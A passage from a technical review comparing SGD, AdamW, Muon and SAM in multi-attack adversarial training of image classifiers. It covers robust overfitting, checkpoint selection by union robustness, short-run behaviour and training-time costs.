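The table gives union robustness at the best and last checkpoints, in that order, for the networks Yan and colleagues trained on the ℓ∞ + ℓ1 mix. The ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet and the others on CIFAR-10.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 40.37 → 35.07 | 36.53 → 32.38 | 39.27 → 37.83 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 37.74 → 31.36 | 37.15 → 34.99 | 37.89 → 37.09 |
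| WideResNet-34-20 | 36.51 → 33.26 | 34.65 → 34.63 | 39.15 → 11.10 |
| ViT-B | 29.62 → 24.80 | 12.02 → 13.53 | 27.03 → 19.15 |
| ViT-L | 32.50 → 26.64 | 11.23 → 10.59 | 28.18 → 21.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.17 → 7.76 | 2.49 → 6.35 | 16.21 → 2.50 |

Muon loses least on the two smaller convolutional networks, where it drops about 1 point between the best and last checkpoints and SGD drops 5 to 6. On WideResNet-34-10, the two tie at the best checkpoint, but Muon leads by almost 6 points at the last. On ViT-B, Muon loses 8 points and SGD loses 5, while on ViT-L they lose similar amounts. Southworth and colleagues found that Muon can overfit more than AdamW in ordinary training with light augmentation, which may partly explain its losses on the transformers. Each figure comes from one run, and each last-checkpoint figure comes from a single epoch, so small differences mean little.

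The collapse on WideResNet-34-20 comes entirely from ℓ1 attacks. Between the two checkpoints, Muon's ℓ1 accuracy falls from 47.68% to 11.10%, while ℓ∞ accuracy falls by only 2 points, ℓ2 accuracy barely changes and clean accuracy rises by 10 points. On ImageNet, Muon's ℓ1 accuracy falls from 18.12% to 2.98%, and its ℓ∞ accuracy halves. Yan and colleagues write that Muon's ℓ1 accuracy also drops sharply after ℓ∞ training on WideResNet-34-20, but they report 5.30% and 5.15% for that run, so it was close to zero at both checkpoints.

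A sudden failure against one kind of attack resembles catastrophic overfitting, a separate problem that usually affects training with single-step attacks. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked catastrophic overfitting in a ResNet-18. Within one epoch, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy rose and the network still resisted the single-step attack used in training.

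Yan and colleagues trained with ten or more attack steps, so this explanation is only a guess. One could check it by attacking held-out images after every epoch with both the ℓ1 attack used in training and a much longer one. If accuracy fell only under the longer attack, the training attack would have stopped finding the network's weaknesses.

SAM overfits much less than Muon. After joint training, SAM's union robustness falls by 0.1 points on WideResNet-34-10 and rises by 1 point on ViT-B. At the last checkpoint, SAM beats Muon in seven of the eight comparisons, and its leads on ViT-B are 4 to 13 points.

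Sharpness might also explain some of Muon's late losses. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network on clean CIFAR-10 images and measured sharpness as the rise in loss when they perturbed the weights in proportion to their size. With a decaying learning rate, sharpness was 0.71 for Muon, 0.56 for Adam and 0.32 for SGD. With a constant rate, the order reversed. The gap between training and validation accuracy was similar for all three optimisers, so the sharper solutions did no visible harm in ordinary training.

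### Choosing a checkpoint when several attacks count

Yan and colleagues chose every best checkpoint by its ℓ∞ accuracy, which distorted some comparisons after training on ℓ1 or ℓ2 alone. This rule can also fail after training on the ℓ∞ + ℓ1 mix, if ℓ∞ is no longer the hardest attack. With AdamW on ImageNet, it led them to pick a network with 7.62% ℓ∞ accuracy and 2.49% union robustness over the final one, which had 7.28% and 6.35%.

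For training against several attacks, they recommend selecting by union robustness on validation images:

1. Hold out some training images, for example 1,000.
2. After each epoch, attack each held-out image under every threat model that matters.
3. Keep the network with the highest union robustness, and report its accuracy on separate test images.

Yan and colleagues say this adds no training overhead, but the validation attacks take some time. Three ten-step attacks on 1,000 images need about 5% as much computation as one epoch of training on CIFAR-10. Skipping the remaining attacks on an image once one has succeeded would reduce the computation.

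With 1,000 images and a true union robustness of 40%, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.5 points. The highest of 100 noisy scores tends to be too high, so the final measurement needs separate images.

### Does Muon help in short training runs?

Yan and colleagues also plotted robustness while training PreActResNet-18, and by epochs 10 to 15 union robustness was about 40–44% with Muon, 25–35% with SGD and 30–38% with AdamW. They conclude that Muon reaches SGD's level of robustness in roughly a third of the training budget.

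This is good evidence that Muon starts fast, but it does not show that Muon would beat SGD in a run planned for 15 epochs. SGD was still at its initial learning rate, which was probably too high and was not cut until about epoch 33. A 15-epoch schedule would cut the rate much earlier. The 15-epoch FastAT run by Pang and colleagues is evidence that SGD can do well in short runs.

The plotted values also differ from those in the tables. Muon's curve reaches 44%, but its best checkpoint scores 39.27% on the test set. SGD's curve ends at about 40%, and its last checkpoint scores 35.07%. The plots may use a small validation set or a weaker attack.

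Yan and colleagues write that AdamW starts slowly but has a "higher asymptote", which contradicts their own figures. They put AdamW's final level at about 36%, compared with 40% for Muon and SGD. In the table, AdamW's union robustness falls from 36.53% at the best checkpoint to 32.38% at the last.

The evidence on short schedules is clearer for ordinary training. Boissin, Massena and colleagues (2026) compared Muon and SGD on clean images in *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective*. They used the standard version of Muon, which reshapes convolution weights into matrices.

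| Dataset and network | Epochs | SGD | Muon | Muon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1 | 30.47 | 54.05 | 23.6 |
| | 30 | 70.25 | 74.82 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer network | 1 | 84.99 | 87.18 | 2.2 |
| | 8 | 91.25 | 94.02 | 2.8 |

On ImageNet, Muon's lead shrinks quickly with longer training, although Boissin and colleagues describe a hyperparameter search only for the Muon variants. In Zhong and colleagues' tuned 120-epoch runs on the same architecture, Muon had no lead. On CIFAR-10, the lead did not shrink between one and eight epochs. Čović and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately for 16 epochs and still found 94% for Muon, against 92% for SGD and Adam.

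Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, attribute this "fast-then-slow" behaviour to Muon's fixed step size, which makes it overshoot near a solution. In their experiments on a small language model, Muon with a constant learning rate progressed quickly at first and then stalled. Lowering the rate reduced the stalling but slowed early progress. Their results suggest that switching from Muon to AdamW late in training can keep the fast start and improve the finish.

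In adversarial training, robust overfitting begins after the same learning-rate cut that lets Muon settle. A natural design would therefore be a short Muon run that ends soon after the first cut. A fair test would fix the number of epochs, tune the learning rate and the timing of the cut for each optimiser, and select checkpoints on held-out images.

### Training time

Muon adds little to the cost of adversarial training. Yan and colleagues report these times for 100 epochs on WideResNet-34-20:

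| Optimiser | ℓ∞ + ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 51 h 59 min | 51 h 47 min | 52 h 18 min | 51 h 49 min |
| AdamW | 52 h 6 min | 51 h 52 min | 52 h 21 min | 51 h 56 min |
| Muon | 52 h 45 min | 52 h 29 min | 53 h 4 min | 52 h 32 min |

Training with Muon takes 42 to 46 minutes (about 1.4%) longer than with SGD, or 0.07 seconds more per 4.8-second step. SAM added about 12% to training time.

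The optimiser has little effect on the total computation because the attack takes up about 87% of the arithmetic in each training step, by the rough count used for SAM, and requires the same computation whichever optimiser is used. Muon's extra work depends on the size of the weight matrices, not on the number of images or attack steps.

Muon reshapes the widest convolutions in WideResNet-34-20 into matrices of 1,280 × 11,520. Five Newton–Schulz rounds on one of these matrices take about 190 billion multiplications. Computing the attack and weight gradients for a batch of 128 images takes about 2.8 trillion in the same layer, so Muon adds about 7% to the multiplications there. In the narrower layers it adds less than 1%. The average over the network is about 2.6%, the same order of magnitude as the measured 1.4%.

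The timings also suggest that Yan and colleagues used Muon to orthogonalise the convolutions, although their written algorithm has no reshaping step for them. If Muon had updated only the final classification layer, it should have taken about as long as AdamW, which added 3 to 7 minutes, but Muon added more.

Muon adds proportionally more training time when the attack takes less compute. In Boissin and colleagues' 30-epoch runs without attacks, Muon took 114 minutes and SGD took 94, though times varied by about 10 minutes between runs. With single-step adversarial training, the relative increase falls between those for training without attacks and multi-step adversarial training.

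Faster attacks can also save far more time than the choice of optimiser adds. Pan used single-step training and, to guard against catastrophic overfitting, reset the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on validation images dropped sharply. On CIFAR-100 this reached 27.15% under AutoAttack, 0.25 points above a multi-step reference, with roughly half the computation. Halving a 52-hour run would save about 26 hours, while Muon adds 45 minutes.
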